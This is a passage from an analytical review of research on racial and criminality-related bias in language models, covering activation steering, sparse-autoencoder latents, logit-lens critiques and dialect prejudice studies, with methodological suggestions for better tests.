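| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 | 13.62 | 0.71 | 1.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 10.30 | 2.29 | 3.75 |

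In Llama 3 8B, constant steering removed nearly all of the measured bias but lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, probably because the vector pushed the model towards answering "can't be determined" even when the text gave the answer. Comparing only bias scores would favor constant steering over the version with the detector, even though constant steering led to far more wrong answers.

The gains with the detector would probably be smaller on new questions, because Li and colleagues trained it on 80% of a pool that contained all 58,492 BBQ questions, and BBQ was also their main test. The pool also included over 10,000 MMLU questions, which taught the detector to stay inactive on that exam, so the losses of at most 0.4 points on MMLU are less informative. But scores on two sets of science questions outside the pool hardly changed either.

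How well the method transferred depended on the task. On UnQover, another set of questions that the text leaves open, accuracy rose in all six models. In Llama 3 8B it rose from 20.8% to 58.0%, while a competing prompt-based method reached 99.8%. On CrowS-Pairs, the models initially gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 68 to 71% of cases, and this share fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. When the models continued texts freely, GPT-4's ratings of stereotyping fell by 0.2 to 6.1 points out of 100.

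As with the vectors of Siddique and colleagues, the gains were largest on multiple-choice questions like those used to build the vector, and small on tests of which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. This would be expected if the vectors mostly represent declining to guess, which doesn't have to change what the model associates with a group.

### What a smaller gap shows

If this edit closes a gap and equally large edits along other directions don't, that shows the model used something along the direction, but not why the gap existed. A model might prefer Black candidates because it associates their names with some quality, or because training taught it to favour groups that face discrimination. Moving the race projection to the midpoint would block both. Karvonen and Marks similarly say that their edit needn't remove general associations, such as the one between nurses and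 caregiving.

A model that treats demographic groups equally in one test may still represent them differently. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) computed a direction for expertise and found that moving activations along it changed hiring decisions. The signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups, even where the decisions didn't directly reveal a difference. This could affect decisions in another setting, for example if the employer became more selective.

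The gap between groups can also shrink because the model answers fewer requests. For example, a model might recommend 60% of one group and 50% of another. If an edit makes it refuse half of all requests at random, the rates fall to 30% and 25%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5, but the model is just as biased as before when it answers.

A general shift towards "yes" has a similar effect. Adding 3 to the log-odds of every recommendation raises the same 60% and 50% to 96.8% and 95.3%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.5, but the group still changes the log-odds by as much as before.

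*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for instructions to ignore race and gender. The instructions mostly reduced the measured bias. But they moved the models' answers further from those the same models gave when the prompt contained no information about race or gender, and often changed how likely the models were to say "yes".

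That comparison would also be a good test for edited activations. A researcher could remove the name from each CV, record the unedited model's decisions, and check whether the edited model makes the same decisions when the name is present. An edit that closes the gap between groups by accepting or rejecting nearly everyone would fail this test.

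## Criminality: two studies examined

Two studies examine criminality in language models, one starting from the word "criminal" and the other from race. In *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Yash Aggarwal and colleagues examine how six models represent the word and how they choose between criminals and other people. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) find the sparse autoencoder latent that best predicts whether a patient is Black, then look at what else activates it. The second design comes much closer to testing a stereotype because it includes a social category.

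### Fifty choices between criminals and other people

Aggarwal and colleagues used 50 prompts about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In their example, the car is about to kill either two criminals or two women, and the prompt asks which pair it should save. The criminals are Choice 0 and the women are Choice 1. The other prompts replace the women with other groups.

The six models are two small ones, two instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two *distilled* models of the same size, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. The analysis has five steps:

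1. The *logit lens* converts the activation at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. This tracks when "Criminal" overtakes the other option.
2. A comparison of attention finds the heads that attend more to the criminals' tokens than to the other group's.
3. Ablation removes the output of each of these heads and measures the change in the probability of "Criminal". The paper calls this activation patching, although it copies nothing from another run.
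4. "Semantic direction analysis" computes an axis from lists of positive and negative words, then projects concepts such as "Criminal" and "Scientist" onto it.
5. The last step multiplies the vector for "Criminal" by the weights that determine what a head writes to the residual stream, to see which tokens the head would promote.

| Model | Probability of "Criminal" | Layer where "Criminal" moves ahead | Change from removing the top head |
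|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 4B | 100% | 0 | 0.0030 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.3% | 27 | 0.0177 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.4% | 10 | 0.0158 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 8 | 0.0023 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 95.7% (normalised) | 13 | 0.0038 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 58.6% (normalised) | 4 | 0.0135 |

Aggarwal and colleagues call this a U-curve of bias, in which small models are biased against criminals, larger ones are not, and distillation brings the bias back. They also report that distillation moved neutral concepts closer to "Criminal", which was at the negative extreme in all six models.

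### Which choice is the biased one?

Since the prompt asks whom to save, a high probability of "Criminal" means the model would save the criminals. The paper calls this the prejudiced choice, but elsewhere it defines criminal bias as consistently choosing the *non-criminal* group, because the label alone is enough reason to sacrifice someone. By that definition, Llama 3.1 8B is the most biased of the six models, and the U-curve is inverted.

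A model might also misread the question, because the prompt mentions who will die before it mentions who should be saved. Asking each question twice, once with "save" and once with "sacrifice", would test for this.

The wording closely follows *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024). They compared 19 models' answers to such dilemmas with about 40 million human answers, and grouped criminals with homeless people as low in social status. Aggarwal and colleagues have no human baseline, so their results can't show whether a model is harsher on criminals than people are.

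Even a clear preference for saving women over criminals wouldn't show a stereotype about who commits crimes, because the prompt already states which people are criminals. The study doesn't test any racial group.

### An answer that is always option 0

The criminals are Choice 0 in the example, and the paper's formula for normalised probabilities uses the token "0" for "Criminal" and "1" for the other group. If the order never changes, a model biased toward answering "0" will appear to prefer criminals.

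Preferences like this are common. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces them mainly to models giving some option labels a higher probability regardless of what the options contain. They can also depend on model size and reasoning, both of which vary along the U-curve. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to exam questions between positions A and D. With five worked examples and no reasoning, accuracy varied by 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.4 for Qwen3-32B. When the models reasoned step by step, the figures were 5.5 and 1.1. Those questions had right answers, so a moral dilemma may leave even more room for a preference between labels.

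Aggarwal and colleagues' results also vary surprisingly little between prompts. They report each model's effect size as Cohen's *d*, the distance from chance divided by the standard deviation. For the distilled Llama, *d* is 2.49, so if chance is 50%, the standard deviation is (58.6 − 50) / 2.49, or about 3.5 percentage points. The model's preference stayed near 59% even though the group opposite the criminals kept changing. A slight preference for the token "0" would produce this pattern.

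The effect size for Llama 3.1 8B (−0.84) can't be right if chance is 50%. It would require a standard deviation of 59 points, which is impossible for probabilities between 0 and 100%.

### What the logit lens can show

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, relies on the residual stream being a running sum. If **a** is the activation at some layer, the model's final scores for the next token are

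scores = Norm(**a** + everything later layers add) W_U

Norm rescales the activation, and W_U is the matrix that converts it into a score for every token. The logit lens leaves out the later layers:

lens scores = Norm(**a**) W_U

This treats intermediate activations as if they were in the format that W_U decodes, which they often aren't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased toward some tokens until the very end of the network. The paper's alternative, the *tuned lens*, applies a linear correction at each layer, trained to bring the predictions as close as possible to the model's final output.

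The lens is least reliable in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that its top predictions are hard to trust. It therefore means little that "Criminal" led from layer 0 in the 4B Qwen model. At that depth, attention has had at most one chance to copy information about the two groups to the last token. A lead for "0" could come from the lens or from a general preference for that token.

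"Criminal" also counts as leading whenever it is more probable than the other option, however small both probabilities are. In Llama 3.1 8B, it became the more probable option at layer 8, but its average probability did not exceed 4.3% at any layer.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the later layers of the 7B and 8B models filter out a biased signal. But in Qwen 2.5 7B, the probability of "Criminal" was highest at the last layer (layer 27, counting from zero). The other option moved back ahead because its probability rose even more. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the model may not use the information the lens finds in an activation.

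### Comparing unlike models

The 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and the 58.6% for its distilled counterpart are different kinds of number. The first is a share of the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The second counts only two tokens:

P("0") / (P("0") + P("1"))

Aggarwal and colleagues normalised the distilled models' probabilities because these models had learned to write out their reasoning before answering and so gave both tokens much lower probabilities. If Llama 3.1 8B gave "0" a probability of 0.8% and "1" a probability of 1%, its normalised figure would be 44%, fairly close to 58.6%. If it gave "1" a probability of 90% instead, the figure would be 0.9%. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the model chose the non-criminal group, which suggests only that its normalised figure was below 50%.

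The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the distilled models started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the study compares them with the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. If instruction training taught the Instruct versions to avoid a bias, distillation didn't undo that training, because the distilled models never had it.

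One of the small models is probably misnamed too. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists no model with 4 billion parameters, and the 3B model has only 16 attention heads per layer, too few for the "head 18" in the results. Qwen3-4B would fit, with 32 heads per layer and 36 layers. If that is the model, it comes from a newer generation than the 7B model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from larger ones, which would make the contrast between small and distilled models less clear.

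### Heads with small effects

Removing the top head changed the probability of "Criminal" by less than 2 percentage points in every model. The reported changes are all positive, although removing a head that drives the bias should lower the probability. They are probably drops written without a minus sign, since the 4B model was already at 100% and couldn't increase.

Aggarwal and colleagues highlight an effect size of 7.55 for the top head in the distilled Llama. The average change was 0.0135, which implies a standard deviation of 0.0018, so the effect was very consistent but small. They also say that single heads matter more in distilled models. That holds for Llama, but the top head in the distilled Qwen had a smaller effect than the one in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.0038 against 0.0158).

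The order of the options also affects this analysis. If the criminals always come first, a head that mostly attends to the first option will appear to track criminals.

In the distilled Qwen, influential heads would promote tokens such as "dirty", "punishable" and "worthless" for "Criminal". These tokens are suggestive, but the top head changed the answer by less than half a percentage point. Testing the same heads with words like "liar" and "table" would show whether the response is specific to criminals.

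### A valence axis with another name

The fourth step measures how bad a concept is, so we would expect "Criminal" to be near the negative end. The paper calls the negative half of the axis "criminal valence" and describes "Scientist" and "Citizen" as crossing into it after distillation. More literally, those words crossed zero on a good–bad axis. The paper doesn't give the word lists or the layer, so readers can't check how much of the negative list concerns crime.

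Crossing zero doesn't show that two concepts have moved closer together. Suppose "Criminal" is at 4 and "Scientist" is at −1 in one model. If every word is 2 units higher in another model, they will be at 6 and 1. "Scientist" has crossed zero, but the distance between the words is still 5. Even a smaller distance might just reflect a different scale, because each model has its own axis and its own typical activation length. The change in distance would mean more if compared with the spread of several hundred unrelated words.

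The axis can't explain the difference in choices either, because "Criminal" was the most negative concept both in models that gave it a probability of 0.8% and in models that gave it 100%.

### Repairing the experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than definitive because they have only 50 prompts. They add that a choice between two groups simplifies contextual bias, that they studied only two model families, and that their methods give only a partial view of what happens inside a model. Increasing the number of prompts to 5,000 would not fix most of the problems above, but changing the design could.

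The first change is to present every choice in both orders, as Jin and colleagues did and as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes as standard practice. Write L₁ for the log-odds of choosing the criminals when they are option 0, and L₂ for the log-odds when they are option 1. Then

preference for criminals = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

preference for "0" = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

For the distilled Llama, 58.6% corresponds to L₁ = 0.35. If swapping the options gave L₂ = −0.35, the model would have no preference for criminals and a preference of 0.35 for "0". If L₂ were also 0.35, the model would have a preference of 0.35 for criminals and none for "0". Both numbers are worth reporting because *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) shows that a model that always picks the same label looks neutral when results from the two orders are averaged.

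The wording should vary too. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) uses seven versions of the trolley problem, including one that negates the question and one that describes the scenario without calling it the trolley problem. Changing the number of people on each side would measure how strong a preference is. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) does this with choices such as saving five young people or six old people. Finding that a model switches to saving the criminals only when they outnumber the women ten to one would be more informative than a single probability.

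Testing other labels would help show what the model is responding to. "People acquitted of theft" still concerns crime but doesn't imply guilt, and "liars" conveys disapproval without involving crime. To study distillation, researchers should compare each distilled model with the model it was trained from, using the same probability measure for both and letting both reason before answering.

### A latent that predicts race

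Ahsan and Wallace used hospital discharge summaries from adults who reported their race as Black or White. They ran the summaries through Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and converted the activations at a middle layer into about 16,000 latents. They recorded each latent's highest value in each summary, then trained a logistic regression on these values to predict race, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

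In both models, the latent with the largest weight was most active on words such as "Black" and "African American". On its own, it predicted patients' race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, which suggests that the latent also responds to indirect clues.

The strength of this evidence depends on whose race doctors mentioned. A detector of explicit mentions has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between its detection rates in the two groups. If doctors mentioned race in 4.3% of summaries for each group, a perfect detector of the word "Black" would reach only 0.52. If instead 10% of the patients were Black and every mention was about one of them, 43% of Black patients' summaries would mention race, and the same detector would reach 0.715. Recomputing the AUROC on summaries that don't mention race would show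 whether the result depends on explicit mentions.

The latent was also active on preterm labour and gestational hypertension, which are more common among Black patients in the United States. It was active on incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police, and cocaine use as well. A similar latent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was active on a patient's past jail time for armed robbery and on the imprisonment of another patient's son.

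These examples come from the texts on which the latent was most active, so they don't show how often it responds to such words. They also don't all concern crimes by the patient. Someone with a gunshot wound is usually the victim, and the imprisoned son wasn't the patient.

### Raising the latent

To test whether the latent affects the model's output, Ahsan and Wallace asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent, using 500 summaries of hospital stays. They raised the latent's value *z* by a multiple of the highest latent value in the text:

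z′ = z + α z_max

They then rebuilt the activation from the changed latents. They prompted the model to state the patient's race first, then answer "yes" or "no" and explain its reasoning. The researchers did the same with a latent for White people.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of "yes" answers, Black latent | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Change in share of "yes" answers, White latent | −0.01 | +0.09 |
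| Outputs calling the patient Black, Black latent | 100% | 78% |
| Outputs calling the patient White, White latent | 80% | 100% |

The large difference between the two latents is the strongest evidence in either study that a model links race with something close to crime. The explanations never mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer to "yes" and cited stress, anxiety and medication. The explanation came after the answer, so it is best understood as a justification, but a doctor reading it could not tell from it that race had played a part.

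The result doesn't show how the latent changed the answer. Raising it may have led the model to write "Race: African American", and those words may then have influenced the answer. The latent could also have acted directly, because it responds to jail and violence as well as race. Writing the race into the prompt without raising the latent would test the first explanation. Raising the latent while fixing the first line as "Race: not mentioned" would test the second.

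In another part of the study, the researchers added a patient's race to clinical notes and asked the model about the risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. Compared with "white", "African-American" raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.15, 0.18 and 0.51. These changes would raise a 50% probability to between 54% and 62%. The questions were different, but these effects are much smaller than an increase of 51 or 80 percentage points. Raising the latent may therefore do far more than indicate that a patient is Black.

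The researchers used 100 other summaries to choose the strength α, based on the share of "yes" answers divided by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This favours strengths that produce the effect they were looking for. They used the same procedure for the White latent, which still had little effect, so the choice of α can't easily explain the whole difference.

The White latent is an imperfect control. Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a latent in the middle layers that responded only to White people, because the candidates also responded to phrases like "white blood cell". They used one from a later layer instead, so it had fewer layers in which to affect the answer. They don't report a comparison with random latents, or with latents for poverty or another ethnic group at the same layer as the Black latent.

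### Removing the latent

Removing the latent worked well on a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition and counted how often the patient was Black. They compared removing the latent with telling the models to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Unmodified | Instruction | Latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
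| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The same approach barely helped with real notes and pain-management cases, where the prompt stated the patient's race. Removing seven race-related latents from the smaller model and nine from the larger one reduced the racial gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. It had no effect in the other three tests, and removing latents at five layers didn't improve the results. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the cocaine test.

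The study also reports that removing the latents changed the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores by at most 2.9%. The small reductions in the racial gap are better evidence that the method failed, because a 2.9% change in the difference could be enough to eliminate the gap. For example, if the difference were 5.15 for Black patients and 5.00 for White patients, eliminating the gap would change the difference for Black patients by only 2.9%.

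Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed and more entangled with medical concepts in realistic tasks. Another difference is that a model inventing a patient must write the race itself, so removing a latent that promotes "Black" or "African American" directly makes those words less likely. When the note already states the patient's race, earlier layers can copy that information elsewhere before the intervention. Success with invented patients may therefore show control over a word more than the removal of an association.

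### A stereotype, hospital records or several meanings

The first study places a label on an evaluative scale, which can't show which people a model associates with crime. The second links a social category to crime-related words and tests the link by intervention, so it can provide evidence of a stereotype. But one latent could be active on both "African American" and "incarceration" for at least three reasons other than a stereotype.

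One possible explanation is correlation in the hospital's records. If Black patients' summaries mentioned jail more often, a latent that responded to both race and jail would predict race better than one that responded to race alone, so the regression would tend to select it. But the autoencoders weren't trained on these records, so the correlation can explain why the researchers found this latent, but not why it responded to both.

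The latent may also have several meanings. A dictionary with 16,000 entries has to cover everything in the model's activations, so one entry may represent largely unrelated things. Another latent in the study had an automatic label about vehicle repairs but was active on heart-valve replacements in hospital notes, which is not evidence that the model associates cars with hearts. If a larger dictionary had separate latents for race and incarceration, and raising the race latent no longer made patients seem belligerent, then the original result would largely reflect the combination of the two concepts in one latent.

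A third possibility is that the note has already described the patient as African American, and the latent is still active at "incarcerated" because of that description. Researchers could test this by changing only the earlier description to "white", or by using the sentence "He was incarcerated in 2009" with no other clue to race. If the latent is active on that sentence, an earlier description can't be the reason.

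The invented patients are better evidence of an association than the list of words. Without any intervention, the smaller model linked cocaine with race in its output, describing 88% of patients with a history of cocaine abuse as Black. But we would need the rate for other patients to know how much of that figure is due to cocaine. If the model also described 80% of patients with a broken ankle as Black, most of the 88% would be unrelated to cocaine.

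The evidence is consistent with an association between Black people and several stigmatised things, including drugs, violence and prison. It doesn't separate crime from the others, and belligerence in a hospital isn't a crime. It also doesn't show how strongly the association affects answers when the latent is left unaltered. Ahsan and Wallace note that they used data from one hospital, compared only Black and White patients, and ran their interventions only on Gemma 2 models.

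### How to test a criminality direction

A better test would combine the social categories and interventions of the second study with a direction that stands for crime more specifically than a good–bad axis does:

1. Compute the direction from sentences about people who commit crimes and matched sentences about victims, witnesses and people who do equally bad but legal things. Publish the sentences, the layer and the token.
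2. Check it on new sentences from other writers, including some about minor crimes and some about terrible accidents.
3. Put names typical of several racial groups into the same notes, and ask whether the person is likely to break the law. Don't ask the model to state the person's race, and vary the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no".
4. Compare the groups' projections on the direction, using names that played no part in choosing the direction or the layer.
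5. Copy the projection from the run with one name into the run with another, and measure how much of the gap in the answers closes. Do the same with directions for unpleasantness, poverty and illness.

Suppose names typical of Black Americans raise the log-odds of "yes" by 0.50 compared with names typical of White Americans. The table shows how much that gap might shrink if it came from a specific association with crime, a generally negative association, or neither.

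| Projection copied | Specific link to crime | General negativity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminality | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Unpleasantness | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Criminality with valence removed | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A study that copied only the criminality projection would get 0.30 in both of the first two cases. Before seeing the results, researchers should decide which pattern would count as a link to crime, because they can choose from many layers, tokens and word lists.

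The researchers could also test whether the association runs from crime to race. They could leave race out of the notes, raise the criminality projection at the words that refer to the patient, and ask the model to guess the patient's race. If it guessed "Black" more often, and raising the illness or poverty projection by the same amount had less effect, that would be evidence of such an association.

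## What a representation shows about learned stereotypes

The claim that a model has learned a stereotype about Black people and crime could mean several things. Suppose a model is told that a phone disappeared from an office while Darnell and Connor were there, and it has to identify who took it. The table lists four claims about the model, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
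|---|---|
| The model distinguishes the groups. | A probe separates names typical of Black and White Americans, including names that played no part in its training. |
| It associates a group with an attribute. | One group's names project further towards "criminal", and valence, word frequency and similar confounds don't explain the gap. |
| It falls back on the association when the text is ambiguous. | It names Darnell more often than Connor when nothing points to either, whichever name comes first. |
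| It lets the association override evidence about an individual. | It still names Darnell when the text says that a camera filmed Connor taking the phone. |

A probe that perfectly separates "Darnell" from "Connor" doesn't show that the model links either name with crime. Even if "Darnell" projects further towards "criminal" than "Connor" does, the model may still answer "can't tell", because its training may have taught it to do so when a text doesn't answer the question. A model that names Darnell when it has no other evidence may name Connor once it reads about the camera.

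A simple formula shows how an association could combine with evidence:

log-odds of naming Darnell rather than Connor = association + evidence

If the association adds 0.5 to the log-odds of naming Darnell, the model names him 62% of the time when there is no evidence. If the footage of Connor lowers the log-odds by 4, the figure falls to 3%, compared with 2% for a model without the association. A witness who thinks she saw Connor might lower the log-odds by only 1, which gives 38% with the association and 27% without it. An association can therefore distort how a model treats weak evidence even if strong evidence always outweighs it.

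A wrong answer about the footage might also come from poor reading. When Llama answered "grandfather" in Dutch, although the text said the grandson was struggling with the phone, a stereotype could have overridden the text, or the model's Dutch could be weak. Testing the reverse case helps to separate these explanations. If a model is right 95% of the time when the camera filmed Darnell and 80% when it filmed Connor, the names affect how it uses the evidence. If it is right 80% of the time in both cases, it makes many mistakes whichever name is used.

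A researcher would still have to swap the two names' projections on a criminality direction to check whether a link with crime causes such a difference.

### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

A model has to represent a stereotype to recognise it in a social media post, explain why it is wrong, or predict what a bigoted character in a novel will say next. Finding an association between a group and an attribute in the model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to judge people. Text that criticises a stereotype also mentions the group and the attribute together, so a model could learn the association from anti-racist writing as well as from racist writing.

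To tell knowledge from application, a researcher can give the model two tasks. In the first, the model reads statements and says which of them are common stereotypes. In the second, it makes decisions about individuals, with no mention of stereotypes, while the researcher changes only the names. The researcher then removes the association from the activations and repeats both tasks. The results might look like this:

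| | Stereotypes recognised, before → after | Gap between names, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the stereotype | 90% → 60% | 0 → 0 points |
| Model that knows and applies it | 90% → 60% | 12 → 3 points |

Both models represent the stereotype and use it to recognise biased statements, but only the second uses it to judge people. The recognition task also reveals a possible drawback of the edit, since a model that can no longer recognise stereotypes would be worse at moderating content.

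Asking a model whether it agrees with a stereotype can't replace the second task, because a model can reject the statement "Black people are criminals" and still make different decisions about people depending on their names.

### When "black" means a colour

Sun and colleagues found a large gap between the word associations Llama 3 models agreed with and those they produced. In explicit prompts, the researchers asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the same words itself. The negative words concerned unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter model linked "black" with the negative words, before and after *alignment*, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human values.

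| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, with colour specified | – | 93.6% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% |

Random pairing would score 50% on the implicit prompts. Alignment nearly eliminated explicit agreement but made the implicit pairing much more common. When the prompts used names, however, the aligned model scored below 50%.

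To find out what "black" and "white" meant to the model, Sun and colleagues copied the activations at those words into another prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. They did this in the 8-billion-parameter models and computed

race-blind score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

A positive score means the activation pushed the answer towards colour. In the aligned model, the score for the ambiguous words was 0.188, almost the same as for words that clearly meant colours (0.189). The score for names was −0.345. In the base model, the score for the ambiguous words was close to zero (−0.022).

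Sun and colleagues propose that a model's safety training takes effect only when the model represents race. They tested this by replacing the activations at "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", which lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered the share to 42.4%.

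The interventions show that the racial meaning affects the pairing, but not that the original pairing was about people. If the model represented "black" as a colour, it may have paired the word with "revolver" because many guns are black, and with "guilty" because English often uses black for bad things and white for good ones. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for judging how an answer might affect readers. The result for names is more relevant evidence of what the model associates with Black people, and it shows no bias against them.

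Fine-tuning only the early layers also reduced the share of biased answers to questions about race in the Bias Benchmark for QA, from 46.5% to 26.4%. The share of questions the model failed to answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%, so non-answers explain little of the improvement. But the fine-tuning examples also discussed discrimination. In one, White and Black employees experience workplace policies differently because of bias. The model may therefore have learned to be careful about discrimination as well as to represent race.

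### Why adding race and removing it can both reduce bias

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring by removing the difference between groups along race directions. The advice to strengthen the representation of race comes from a task different enough to explain the apparent contradiction.

In the hiring experiment, the bias was a difference in how the model treated CVs that differed only in race information, so removing that information removes the bias, whatever caused it. The word-pairing task requires the model to treat "black" and "white" differently. Removing the racial meaning would still leave the colours and their associations. Adding it can trigger behaviour the model learned in safety training.

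The direction of the bias also fits this explanation. The models favoured Black candidates when they could infer race from a CV, and Llama stopped linking the Black side of the pair with negative words when it was given names instead of colour words. In both cases, recognising race seems to have shifted the model in favour of Black people, which counteracted a bias in the word-pairing task but created one in hiring.

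The studies used different models, so this is still a hypothesis. One could test it by adding race activations to the hiring prompts and applying midpoint editing to the word-pairing prompts with names. If the hypothesis is right, adding race activations to CVs that only hint at race should increase the preference for Black candidates.

### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect can suggest a speaker's race without naming it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models tweets in African American English and in mainstream American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The models completed sentences such as "A person who says … tends to be", and the researchers compared the probability of each adjective after the two versions. They call this method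 *matched guise probing*, although it measures outputs and does not train a classifier on activations, as "probing" might suggest.

When the prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded in a series of experiments with people since 1933. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and noisy text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

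An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives figures for two hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant:

| Decision | African American English | Mainstream English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

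A tweet about a bad dream has no bearing on guilt, so this is evidence that the models rely on an association when they have no relevant information. It doesn't show that dialect would outweigh an alibi or a fingerprint. The models also convicted most speakers of mainstream English without any evidence, so their answers are a poor guide to how a model would behave with a full case file.

Larger models had weaker biases when the prompt named the group, but stronger ones when only the dialect indicated it. Training with human feedback also made the adjectives more favourable mainly when the prompt named the group. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans was −0.22 in GPT-3 and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had received this training. For speakers of the dialect, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03. This fits the account of Sun and colleagues, in which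 safety training changes how a model responds to race only when the model recognises race as the topic. However, all twelve models date from 2023 or earlier.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, May 2026) reports similar biases in Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and aggression. When they rated each tweet separately, tweets in African American English received lower scores on positive traits and higher scores on negative ones, though many of the differences were small. When the models were given both versions of a tweet together, the gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about 52% on average. The increase was weaker in Llama models other than 3.1 8B. A test that gives a model one text at a time could therefore underestimate the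 bias of a system that ranks applicants.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse in the side-by-side test. Kondapally and colleagues present this as a contradiction of the 2024 findings, but those came from asking models about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet as African American English. A model could avoid insulting a group of people and still rate its dialect as less articulate. They also asked about the content of the tweet, not its author, so a low score for sophistication may partly be a judgement of informal writing.

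Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate race from the prestige of a dialect. They used 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, with the two American versions taken from an existing collection of tweets and their translations. They then compared the probabilities that ten models gave to housing-related adjectives. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than mainstream American English, and Nigerian Pidgin did worst overall. But Nigerian Standard English, which has the prestige of a formal variety, did better than American English when the prompt concerned choosing a tenant. It did worse when the relationship was closer, such as choosing a roommate.

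The two Nigerian varieties fared very differently, which a bias against Nigerians alone can't explain, so prestige seems to matter. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, but some of the penalty may still be a response to how that model writes the dialect.

Activations don't necessarily reveal how much a dialect will affect a model's performance. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared activations for the same content in standard English and in dialect. In tests of the output, it also compared dialect with standard English that had altered characters. It concludes that dialect may look much like noise in the activations and still lead to worse results. Measuring the distance between two activations therefore can't replace testing how the model treats the speakers.

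### Warmth and competence

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, looked for similar judgements in the activations themselves. They used the *stereotype content model*, a theory from psychology that describes impressions of people along two dimensions: warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions).

Researchers asked three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Each model wrote about 275,000 messages. The researchers then trained linear probes to recover the warmth and competence of the traits from the activations. The best probes had F1 scores of roughly 75 to 90 out of 100, and they beat a bag-of-words classifier in most layers.

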